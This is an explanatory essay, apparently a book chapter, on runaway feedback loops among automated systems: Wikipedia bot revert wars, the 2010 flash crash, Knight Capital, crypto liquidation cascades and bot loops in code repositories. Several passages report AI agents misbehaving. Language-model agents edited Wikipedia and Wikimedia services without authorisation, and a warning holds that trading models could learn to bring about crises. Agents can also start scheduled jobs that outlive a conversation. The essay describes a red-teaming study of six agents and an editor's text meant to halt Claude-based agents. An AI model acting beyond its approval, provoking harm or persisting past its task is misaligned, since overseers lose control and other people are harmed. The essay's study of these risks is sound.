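The longest exchange of reverts that Geiger and Halfaker describe was between Mathbot and FrescoBot, over two forms of link that looked the same to readers. Mathbot maintained 54 index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote each link in a long form that gave the title twice. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form in its next daily update. The bots exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. That is about 20 rounds, or one every six weeks or so, which fits FrescoBot's schedule.

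Each bot ran on a timer and corrected the other's corrections, without needing a notification from the other. The exchange was a livelock with a gain of 1 and a very long delay, and it would have gone on indefinitely even if every person had stopped editing.

AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II were much faster. In July 2016 they made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, an average of one every two hours and twenty minutes. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, though its edit summaries still described this as "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The same thing happened on 15 pages, for a total of 396 reverts.

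RussBot and Cydebot both worked correctly but had contradictory instructions. Wikipedia had two category names for games on the same Nintendo console, one short and one long. The long name redirected to the short one, so RussBot moved any article filed under the long name. On 20 August 2009 editors decided to use the long name instead. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove the old redirect. Cydebot moved them to the long name, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again.

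None of these fights could grow the way the exchange among the three comment bots in *tides* did. Those bots answer messages, so every additional message gives the others more to do. A repair bot responds to the current state of a page, so once one bot has fixed the page, a second has nothing to do. On a single page, each edit therefore causes at most about one more. The total can become large only if the fight lasts a long time or spreads to many pages, which could happen if a faulty bot had access to millions of articles.

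### How the fights ended

In all three cases, somebody noticed the problem and contacted the people responsible for the bots. RussBot's developer, who was watching the bot closely, found and removed the forgotten redirect, then wrote to Cydebot's developer to suggest a safeguard. Several editors complained about Cyberbot II, and its developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it. The link-syntax fight lasted more than two years, but the developer fixed the problem after somebody raised it on a discussion page.

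A related dispute about Mathbot was harder to resolve because people disagreed, not just the bots. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar names. Other bots replaced those links because the site's guidelines discourage them. Mathbot's developer argued that the lists were useful to mathematics editors as they were. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, Mathbot began to follow the guidelines in the public lists and to keep separate lists for the editors. Stopping the bots would have ended the reverts but not the disagreement about what the lists were for.

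Wikipedia's bot policy makes it easier to reach a bot's operator. On the English edition, an operator must apply for approval of each task and show that other editors want it done. A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial first. The bot needs its own account, recognisable as a bot's, with a user page that names the operator. Operators must answer questions and repair any damage, or they can lose their approval. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use. If that isn't enough, any administrator can block the account, which stops its edits even if its program keeps running.

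Approval did not prevent the three fights. According to a 2008 comment on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), trials typically covered 50 or 100 edits. Even if such a trial had included the pages that Mathbot and FrescoBot shared, it would probably have ended before their first round did. The trouble between RussBot and Cydebot began with an instruction that somebody gave long after a trial could have helped. Approval is better at filtering out unwanted tasks and making sure someone is answerable when a bot causes problems. A cap of one revert per page would have cut the longer fights short, though it could have left some references broken.

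Blocking a bot is quick once somebody asks for it, but a person has to notice the problem first. The 2008 discussion began after an editor checked a list of recent changes and found that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute. Current policy generally allows up to twenty a minute without special permission.

Even when editors can find the operator, repairs aren't always quick. Newcomb and Mangane describe how RonBot wrongly added many footballers to a maintenance category on 7 January 2019. Editors reported it, and its operator seems to have started on repairs two or three days later. In another case, Cyberbot I kept restoring a page that people were trying to change, until one of them moved the page to a new title, where the bot couldn't revert the changes.

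### Every conflict resolved, one after two years

Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedians hadn't already noticed and resolved. This is good evidence that the system works when people see a problem, but weaker evidence about problems that nobody sees. Resolved conflicts are easier for researchers to recognise because they usually leave complaints, replies and a bug fix, while unnoticed ones leave only edits. Geiger and Halfaker still had 962 repeated, fairly quick reverts that they couldn't classify.

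The two-year fight is less worrying than its length suggests. Its 41 edits made no visible difference to readers, so hardly anyone had a reason to look. By contrast, Cyberbot II was damaging references, and people caught it within days. Editors seem to respond faster when harm is visible, which is a sensible use of volunteers' time.

People can safely take days or years to respond only if the loop is slow or the damage is small. Mathbot and FrescoBot made 41 reverts before anyone intervened. Two comment bots that each take ten seconds to answer would post 41 comments in about seven minutes, and almost eight million in 30 months.

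The system also depends on operators who declare their bots. In March 2026, Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, a language-model agent that had been writing articles without approval, IBTimes UK reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). According to Gizmodo, an editor had also tried using text designed to stop any agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, but it didn't work. Unlike that text, a block on the account doesn't depend on how the model responds.

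In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents (Muncaster, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, 2026). Most were tests on practice pages, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents also left notes on one of the foundation's services, but the foundation found no evidence that they had used these to coordinate. Neither this case nor TomWikiAssist's was a feedback loop, but the foundation had to investigate to find out whose agents they were, whereas an editor can look up an approved bot's operator on its user page.

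## The flash crash of 2010 and other fast market loops

The fights between Wikipedia bots were slow enough for people to end them by writing to each other, but a market loop can finish before people have time to respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no economic news explains this pattern.

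### Order books and the traders who fill them

An exchange keeps an order book for everything it trades. The book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the offers to buy a share are 100 at $10.00, 200 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.00. Someone who sells 250 shares at any price uses up the first offer and most of the second, and the price falls by one cent. If the buyer at $9.99 has just cancelled, the same sale lowers the price to $9.00. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, so liquidity depends on offers that traders can withdraw at any moment.

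Many of these offers come from market makers, who buy at one price, sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. They avoid holding large positions because the price may move against them. High-frequency traders use programs that react within thousandths of a second, and they seldom hold a position for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), studied more than 15,000 accounts in the market where the crash began. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for about a third of the trading in the three days before the crash.

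That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The buyer gains if the index rises above the agreed level, and the seller gains if it falls below. No shares change hands. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, since a gain on the futures will offset a loss on the shares. One E-mini was worth about $55,000 at the time.

Investors can also buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. Its price normally moves with the E-mini's because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

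### The afternoon of 6 May

In September 2010, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their staff's reconstruction of the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises it, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length. All times here are New York time.

Investors feared that a European government would default. By 2:30 p.m., the Dow was down about 2.5%, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from about $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

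At 2:32 a mutual fund company, reportedly Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed each minute to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the company had once made a sale of at least this size over five hours, partly by hand.

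At first other traders absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They also bought and sold so rapidly that they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had probably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold SPY and individual shares, so SPY also fell about 3%.

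Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff report called this a "hot potato" effect because the programs kept passing the same contracts to each other. The price dropped another 1.7% in those fifteen seconds, and by the end, offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

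At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover shortly afterwards. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

The strangest prices came after that, in individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened. Some firms stopped offering to buy. Sell orders then met bids of a penny, which some market makers kept in the order book only because they had to quote a price at all times. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges agreed to cancel them.

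### Six feedback paths

Positive feedback amplifies a change and negative feedback counteracts it. The crash involved both.

| Path | Sign |
|---|---|
| Trading volume rises, the fund's program sells more, volume rises further | Positive |
| The price falls, fast traders cut their holdings, the price falls further | Positive |
| The price falls, firms withdraw their offers to buy, each sale moves the price more | Positive |
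| The price falls, stop-loss orders start selling, the price falls further | Positive |
| Futures become cheaper than shares, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, the gap narrows | Negative for the gap, but it carries the fall into shares |
| The price falls, bargain hunters buy, the price rises | Negative |

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) raised the possibility that these orders had triggered one another in some shares. The later report says that many of the orders reaching the emptied order books for shares were stop-loss orders from small investors, but this doesn't establish how many were triggered by other stop-loss sales.

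The first path was weak by itself. Each contract the program sold added one contract to the volume, and so 0.09 contracts to its own sales in the next minute, a gain of 0.09. Reselling raises the gain. If fast traders resold each contract until it had changed hands ten times within the minute, the gain would be 0.9, and at twelve times it would exceed 1. The true gain is hard to work out because much of the volume that day had nothing to do with the fund. The program's design was risky because it treated volume as a sign that buyers were available, and the hot-potato trades produced plenty of volume with almost no net buying.

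### Was the sell order to blame?

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the report the day after it came out. CME said the fund had made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and had done more than half of its selling while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit those in the staff report, which show that the fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume falls behind when trading surges. If volume doubles in a minute, the program's sales are only 4.5% of the new volume.

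A share of total sales is also a poor measure of pressure on the price when fast traders are reselling the same contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders reducing their positions sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, and traders building up positions bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts were more than the difference of about 30,000. The order therefore remains a plausible first cause despite CME's objection, but the objection makes it an unlikely explanation for the final plunge. Other traders did over 95% of the selling during the plunge, and their reactions to falling prices matter more if the fund's direct share was small.

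Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship during the fall did not differ significantly from that of the three previous days. It did change for the slower market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. A big enough order can overwhelm traders with such limits even if they don't react to each other. But the limits also produce the second path in the table, since a program that has reached its limit must sell to the next one. This required only a change in conditions, not a change in anyone's rules, as with the retry loops in overloaded servers. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the staff report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts aren't independent.

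Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, look for the cause in the "toxicity" of earlier orders, roughly the risk that market makers will lose money by trading with people who know more than they do. By their measure, toxicity rose for hours and even days before the crash, which would give market makers a reason to leave. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that the measure peaked after the crash and predicted short-term price swings poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied, under the same title, that their critics had tested a method they didn't advocate. The dispute leaves the measure's value as a warning in doubt. Even if toxic orders did drive market makers away, this would be a feedback loop only if each departure lowered the price and so drove out others.

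Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down before prices collapsed, for which Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence". In that case, the fund could sell only to buyers in the E-mini market, and a large order can cause a crash without a feedback loop when there are few buyers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that E-minis were at one point over 1% cheaper than SPY, and that the fund lost an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million through poor prices. A breakdown in arbitrage is hard to reconcile with the staff report, in which arbitrageurs carried the fall from futures into shares. Both accounts can be partly right if arbitrage slowed but didn't stop.

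### The spoofing case

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao was a spoofer, someone who misleads other traders by placing orders they intend to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders in the book and moved them with the price, staying at least three price steps above the best offer so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold 81 contracts. The orders made up 20–29% of the selling side of the book.

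Sarao's fake orders could have formed a loop with other programs. If those programs treated the orders as a sign of heavy selling and sold too, the price would fall, the fake orders would follow it down, and the pressure would continue. Aldrich and colleagues examined the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, to test whether other traders reacted. They found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. He had also cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance in the order book, but in a court settlement, which is weak evidence about what moved the price. He received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

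The best evidence for a loop is that the price rose after the pause even though the fund was still selling. Within six minutes it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts, more than it had sold during the fall. The fall had apparently come to depend on traders' reactions to each other, which the pause interrupted. This isn't conclusive, because the pause also gave new buyers time to arrive. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible factor, delays in the reporting of SPY trades. The reports had been reaching the market later and later, and the recovery began just after the late ones started to be labeled as delayed.

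### Knight Capital: a missing signal

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a runaway program whose malfunction did not depend on how other traders responded. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the fault.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained old code, unused since 2003, that had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with this setting started the old code again on the eighth server.

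That server received 212 orders and kept sending out smaller orders for each one long after it had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short $3.15 billion of other shares, which it would have to buy back.

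Other traders surely reacted to Knight's orders, which made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. But the router would have kept sending orders whether or not anyone reacted. In the flash crash, programs responded too strongly to each other's trades, whereas Knight's router lacked the negative feedback that should have stopped it. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the fault, but searching for loops between firms would not have.

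### Forced sales in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a feedback loop built into their published rules. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire, and most of the stake is in effect borrowed. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a price fall of about 10% can wipe out a trader's whole deposit, for example when a trader with $1,000 holds a position worth $10,000. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, the position. If the trader had bet on a rise, this means selling, which may lower the price enough to liquidate the next trader.

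The gain depends on how many buyers there are. Suppose $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 1%, and a 1% fall forces another $80 million of sales. The gain is 0.8, so each dollar of forced selling leads to five dollars in total. If half the buyers leave, the same sales lower the price by 2% and force $160 million more, which raises the gain to 1.6.

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts the liquidations at over $19 billion within 24 hours. The data company Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, and its *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* places $6.93 billion of that in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC. The totals cover different periods and probably different sets of exchanges. Public records can't resolve the difference, because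 the exchange Binance no longer releases data on individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live* (2026) therefore had to study the liquidations through their effects on trading and on the number of open contracts.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), which used a log of individual trades, describes the collapse as "subcritical branching", meaning that its gain was below 1. If so, the chain would have died out without fresh selling from elsewhere, but the tariff news caused plenty of it. The loop could still have done much of the damage if the gain was close to 1. The same research found that prices had not been recovering more slowly from small disturbances before the crash, although such slowing is a common warning sign.

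When liquidation can't cover the losses, exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports $2.047 billion of these closures on the exchange Hyperliquid that day, with many accounts affected in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. In principle this dampens the loop, because it matches losers directly with winners and adds no sell orders to the order book. But some of the winners were holding those positions as insurance against losses on other coins, and traders who lose that insurance may have to sell the coins too. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* lists auto-deleveraging and heavy borrowing among the causes of the spiral, and adds that frozen exchange websites kept some traders from moving money to protect themselves.

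### Traders that run on language models

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few AI models might take similar positions and then act alike in a future crisis, amplifying it. The committee also warned that trading models could in future learn that crises are profitable and act to bring them about.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, which might make some bubbles rarer. But they could still be led to follow the crowd when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying others was the best way to do so.

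In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language-model agents trade with each other through a simulated order book. The agents were instructed to act as market makers, bargain hunters or momentum traders, who buy what has been rising, and they kept consistently to those strategies. Some of the simulated markets developed bubbles. The agents traded in rounds, so the simulation can't reproduce anything like the fifteen seconds before the pause in 2010. The agents' consistency isn't necessarily reassuring, because the fund's program in 2010 also followed its instructions exactly, and a momentum trader that sticks to its strategy provides positive feedback for as long as it has money.

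## Loops among bots in software repositories

Bots in a repository react more slowly than trading programs, since most of them have to wait for a machine to start or a test to finish. But they can set each other off in many ways, because bots both create and respond to commits, comments, labels and pull requests. The table lists five common loops.

| Circuit | Trigger and write | Way back | Ends when |
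|---|---|---|---|
| Fixer and test suite | A test fails, and the fixer commits a repair | The commit starts the tests, and one fails | All tests pass |
| Reviewer and author agent | The reviewer comments, and the author agent commits a change | The commit starts another review | The reviewer has no more objections |
| Two formatters with different rules | Someone commits, and one formatter restyles the file and commits it | That commit starts the other formatter, which restyles the file its own way | Someone changes the rules |
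| Two dependency updaters that disagree | One updater raises a library's version | The new version starts the other updater, which lowers it | A person declines to merge |
| A job that commits a generated file | Someone commits, and the job generates the file and commits it | The job's commit starts the job | The file comes out unchanged |

### Objections, quotation marks and version numbers

Companies now market the first two loops as a convenience. Cognition announced in *Closing the agent loop* that its coding agent, Devin, can respond to failed tests and to comments from any bot that writes on a pull request, without a person relaying the messages.

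The fixer's loop usually ends quickly. If 70% of repair attempts work, the gain is 0.3 and the average failure takes about 1.4 attempts. But this average includes failures that the fixer can't repair. If the tests in *tides* fail because the password for a weather service has expired, no change to the code will help, so the gain for that failure is 1, however good the fixer is at repairing others.

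A review loop ends only if the reviewer runs out of objections. A program that checks fixed rules will run out, because its list is finite and it always gives the same code the same verdict. A language model may find something new each time it reads the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of reviewing agents that runs on nearly every pull request at the company. Since its introduction, the share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic says a review starts when someone opens a pull request, so a loop forms only if a team also has the agents review each new commit. In that case, if every revision also had a 54% chance of getting a substantive comment, the average pull request would go through 1/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2, reviews. The true number should be lower if revisions are better than first drafts.

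The author agent can also start a loop by treating every comment as a request. In many projects, a bot comments after the tests pass to report how much of the code they cover. If the author agent responds with another commit, the tests pass again and the bot posts another report, so the loop would continue even though no test fails.

Formatters can create a simpler loop. Suppose one volunteer on *tides* installs a formatter that puts text in single quotation marks, and another installs one that uses double. Each formatter is stable by itself, since running it twice gives the same result as running it once. Together they change the same quotation marks back and forth with every commit, much as Mathbot and FrescoBot did with links on Wikipedia, but in minutes rather than weeks.

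Two dependency updaters seldom form a loop. If both detect the same new version, they open duplicate pull requests, which is a nuisance but not a loop. A loop requires that their rules conflict, for example because one is configured to keep the date library below version 5, and that both can merge their own changes. In most projects a person merges the changes and would presumably notice the second reversal.

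A single updater can produce so much activity that it looks like a runaway loop. Suppose it has 20 open pull requests and rewrites all the remaining ones whenever a maintainer merges one. The first merge causes 19 rewrites, the next 18, and so on, for a total of 190, each with its own test run. The tests may take all afternoon, but the rewrites stop once no pull requests remain open.

An agent can also restart itself by committing code. With Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a team can run the coding agent Claude Code on any GitHub event. A review comment on *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*, a proposed change to that tool, warns that when Claude pushes code, the push counts as an update to the pull request, which starts Claude again. The tool therefore rejects runs triggered by bots unless the team makes an exception. A team may reasonably make one so that Claude can look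 at the dependency updater's pull requests.

### The Gemini CLI label loop

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line program for using its Gemini models. According to Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes*, a Gemini model reads each new issue in the program's repository and chooses labels for its subject, type and priority. Every hour, another job sends the model any issues that have no labels or still have the "status/need-triage" label.

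In January 2026 two workflows came into conflict over this label. Their author, who posts as bdmorgan, explained the cause in the discussion that frontpage mirrors. One workflow, the remover, took the label off under certain conditions. The other, the enforcer, protected labels from outsiders. If anyone who wasn't a maintainer removed a label, it put the label back and posted a friendly message explaining why. Together they worked like this:

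1. The remover takes the label off an issue, acting as the bot gemini-cli.
2. The removal starts the enforcer, which checks whether gemini-cli is a maintainer.
3. It isn't, so the enforcer restores the label and posts its message, also as gemini-cli.
4. The restored label meets the remover's conditions, and the remover takes it off again.

The author had submitted the workflows at ten or eleven at night and gone to bed. By morning, issues across the repository had collected dozens, hundreds or thousands of messages.

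Issue 16728 became the best-known example because its page showed "4609 remaining items", the entries that GitHub had hidden to keep the page short. This figure counts individual entries, not rounds as some readers assumed. Each round left several entries: the label's removal, its restoration and one or two comments. At three or four entries a round, the loop ran for about 1,150 to 1,550 rounds. If it lasted nine hours, a round took 20 to 30 seconds, which is plausible for two jobs that must each start on a fresh machine.

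Both workflows posted under one name, so readers saw what looked like a bot arguing with itself. Several assumed it was a Gemini model, an understandable mistake because a Gemini model does sort issues in this repository. However, another commenter pointed out that the thousands of replies were copies of the same two texts. A language model that composed each reply would probably have varied the wording. A model that chooses between templates could still produce identical replies, but the author's account explains them without one.

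Label conflicts also predate language-model agents. In *x/build/cmd/gopherbot* (August 2018), mark-rushakoff reported that the Go programming language project's bot had removed a label on request and immediately put it back. The bot had probably chosen the label because the issue's title contained the word "documentation". Nothing more seems to have happened, presumably because the bot needed a new request to remove the label again, whereas Gemini CLI's remover needed no request.

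### Three repairs to the enforcer

The author recalled fixing the problem as soon as the team noticed it. The project's release notes, *What's Changed*, list three successive changes to the enforcer by the same developer:

- Number 16746 was meant to prevent the loop "by ignoring all bots".
- Number 16751 extended the enforcer to another label and was also meant to "fix bot loop".
- Number 16762 introduced "robust label enforcement with permission checks".

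The second title suggests that the first repair didn't fully work, though a title is weak evidence. A commenter who identified 16762 as the fix explained that the bot had been failing a check for membership of Google's GitHub organisation. Gemini-cli was allowed to change labels, but the enforcer checked for that permission in the wrong place.

The same release notes include an earlier change, number 16657, which was meant to ensure that need-triage is "never cleared automatically", but the remover was doing exactly that. The two workflows may therefore have been following different decisions about the label, as RussBot and Cydebot did with the Nintendo category. If so, making the enforcer ignore bots ended the loop by letting the removal stand, the opposite of what the earlier change intended.

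The loop did little lasting damage. One commenter guessed that ten people were subscribed to the issue and would have received 46,000 e-mails between them, although GitHub may have combined many of these. Whether the label was on the issue when the loop stopped mattered more than how many times it had changed. If the loop stopped just after a removal, and the issue had other labels, the hourly job would skip the issue and it might never get sorted.

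Readers also had trouble finding out who was responsible for the bot. Its page named an individual they didn't recognise, and one reader doubted that it was an official Google project. A commenter who works for GitHub replied that the owner was a Google employee. Ordinary members of an organisation couldn't create such a bot in its name, so they created it under their own account, and the whole project came to depend on it.

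The repository's published rules still include two that could conflict. Every 15 minutes, one job makes the labels on each pull request match those on its linked issue, removing any that the issue doesn't have. Another job adds a size label whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. If the rules work as written, the matching job should remove the size label, because the issue doesn't have one. That wouldn't start a loop, since the size job doesn't run again until the next commit. But if a maintainer tried to make size labels more reliable by running the size job whenever a label changed, the matching job would remove the size label and the size job would restore it 96 times a day on every linked pull request.

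### The guard that looked like a mistake

One team's release job had worked for some time because of an oversight. Whenever someone pushed a commit to the branch where the team collected finished work, the job raised the program's version number, opened a ticket and prepared a release pull request. If a release pull request was already open, the job only edited its title and description.

The job committed the new version number on the temporary machine where it ran. It pushed this commit to the repository only when it created a new pull request. If a pull request was already open, the commit disappeared when the machine shut down. This unintentionally kept the job from triggering itself.

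Then a developer noticed a real bug, that open release pull requests showed an old version number, and fixed it by sending the commit back in both cases. The same lines now appeared twice, so a second change merged them. Each change looks sensible in review. After that, every push to the branch led to a version commit, which was itself another push to the branch. GitHub's built-in guard against recursive runs didn't apply because the job ran under its own bot account.

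Three weeks later, a developer opened the release pull request and found 119 version commits in a row with no real changes between them. The job had probably opened a similar number of tickets.

The developer who described the incident thought the count would have reached the thousands if the release step had not had to wait for the tests each time. Test time probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The loop made 119 commits in three weeks, or about one every four hours. If a run took half an hour, an unbroken loop would have made about 1,000 commits in that time. Either the tests were extremely slow, or the chain often broke, for instance when a test failed, until someone's next ordinary commit restarted it. If the chain often broke, the gain was slightly below 1.

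A slow loop uses fewer resources, but people may also take longer to notice it. The Gemini CLI team woke up to thousands of messages, whereas five or six version commits a day look much like normal activity in a busy project.

### Replies under the user's name

Claude Code has a feature that watches a pull request and responds to failed tests and review comments. It posts replies through the user's own GitHub account and ends each with a line identifying it as automated. Mercer relays a user's bug report about Claude responding to its own replies in *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*. A reviewer commented, Claude dealt with the comment and replied, and the monitor then presented the reply to Claude as new feedback. Claude tried to address it and replied again. The user saw this happen four times in one session, across two pull requests.

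Ignoring its own account fixed the helper in *tides*, but the same fix doesn't work here because the user and the agent share an account. If the monitor ignored that account, it would also ignore the user's comments, which are probably the ones the user most wants Claude to act on.

The workaround is to instruct Claude to fetch each comment and do nothing if it ends with the automated line. Claude must start a turn to follow this instruction, so each false alarm still uses one turn, but the gain falls to 0 if Claude obeys. The article rests on a single user's report, and Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. The mechanism is still credible because it follows directly from posting under the user's name.

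Replies posted from a shared account can also trigger other bots. According to Mercer, the feature's official guidance warns that Claude's replies can start any automation that runs when a comment is posted. Some teams let trusted people release software by writing a comment, and a bot that checks only the account name can't distinguish a reply by Claude from a command from the user.

### Two reviews at once

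Duplicate reviews are a common false alarm. Suppose the reviewer in *tides* runs when someone opens a pull request and also when someone requests its review. Ana opens a pull request and selects the reviewer on the same form. GitHub registers two events, each of which starts a run, and two nearly identical reviews appear a few seconds apart. To Ana, it looks as if the reviewer is responding to itself.

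The second run began before the first had posted anything, so the first review can't have triggered the second run. This is a race, like the issue labeller's three welcome messages, rather than a loop, where each run begins after the write that triggered it.

A race is more serious inside an existing loop. If the first event arrives twice, two chains run in parallel, and activity stays at double its original level. But if an agent responds to both new commits and pull request updates, each commit it makes to an open pull request triggers two more runs, so the gain is 2. The repository would limit this growth somewhat, because it rejects commits based on an outdated copy of the branch. An agent that fetched the latest copy and tried again would remove that limit.

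### How common are these loops?

Developers differ in how often they have seen these loops. In the discussion of the Gemini CLI case, one commenter had worked with automated tests for an entire career and never seen bots trigger each other endlessly. Another called it an easy trap and had seen it several times. Both accounts can be true, since developers who set up jobs that write to the repository run a risk that others don't.

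Loops would be harder to count in code repositories than on Wikipedia. Repositories keep earlier versions of files, so researchers could look for bots that restore each other's text, as Geiger and Halfaker did. This method would find the formatters that undid each other's changes, but it would miss the release job, which wrote a new version number every time and never returned to an old one. It would also miss loops involving labels and comments. Many repositories are also private. Reported cases are therefore mostly ones that were public, funny or interesting enough for someone to write about, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often loops occur.

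Test results are easier to collect, but they can be misleading. If tests fail more often in projects where coding agents are more active, a loop between fixers and tests could be the cause, but there are also several harmless explanations. Failing tests trigger fixers, so troubled projects will have more agent activity even if every repair works. Difficult projects may have both more failures and more reason to use agents. People often run tests on their own computers and commit only when they pass, whereas an agent may commit unfinished work to find out what is still broken.

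The fixer in *tides* shows how large this effect can be. When it repairs twelve broken tests one at a time, the test suite runs thirteen times and fails twelve, a success rate of 8%. A volunteer who repairs all twelve before committing has a success rate of 100%. The resulting code is equally good, and the fixer's chain stops by itself. A fixer stuck on an expired password would also have a low success rate, and the only difference between the two fixers would be whether the failures change from one run to the next.

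## Loops among language-model agents

Most repository bots respond only to events that their developers foresaw. The helper in *tides* skips comments that contain none of its keywords, so its exchange with the triager can die out. If the owners of both bots replaced them with language-model agents, the gain would rise from 0.9 to nearly 1, because a model can produce a plausible reply to almost any text, even a thank-you or a remark about the weather.

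Such an exchange is also harder to recognise, because two language models can make the same point in new words each time, whereas the thousands of messages in the Gemini CLI repository were copies of the same two texts. The models can also drift off topic. If the helper suggests a guide for beginners and the triager replies with an outline, they are soon working on a project that nobody requested. An agent with access to a command line can also create a scheduled job that keeps running after the conversation has ended.

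The same flexibility can end a loop. A bot with a simple rule to answer every comment will reply to "thanks, that's all", but a language model may treat it as the end of the conversation. Researchers have tested how agents behave in practice only on a small scale.

### Four attempts to start a loop

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six language-model agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a command line, and accounts for e-mail and the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to such tools and stores its notes between conversations. By default, OpenClaw also prompts the agent every thirty minutes to check whether anything needs attention.

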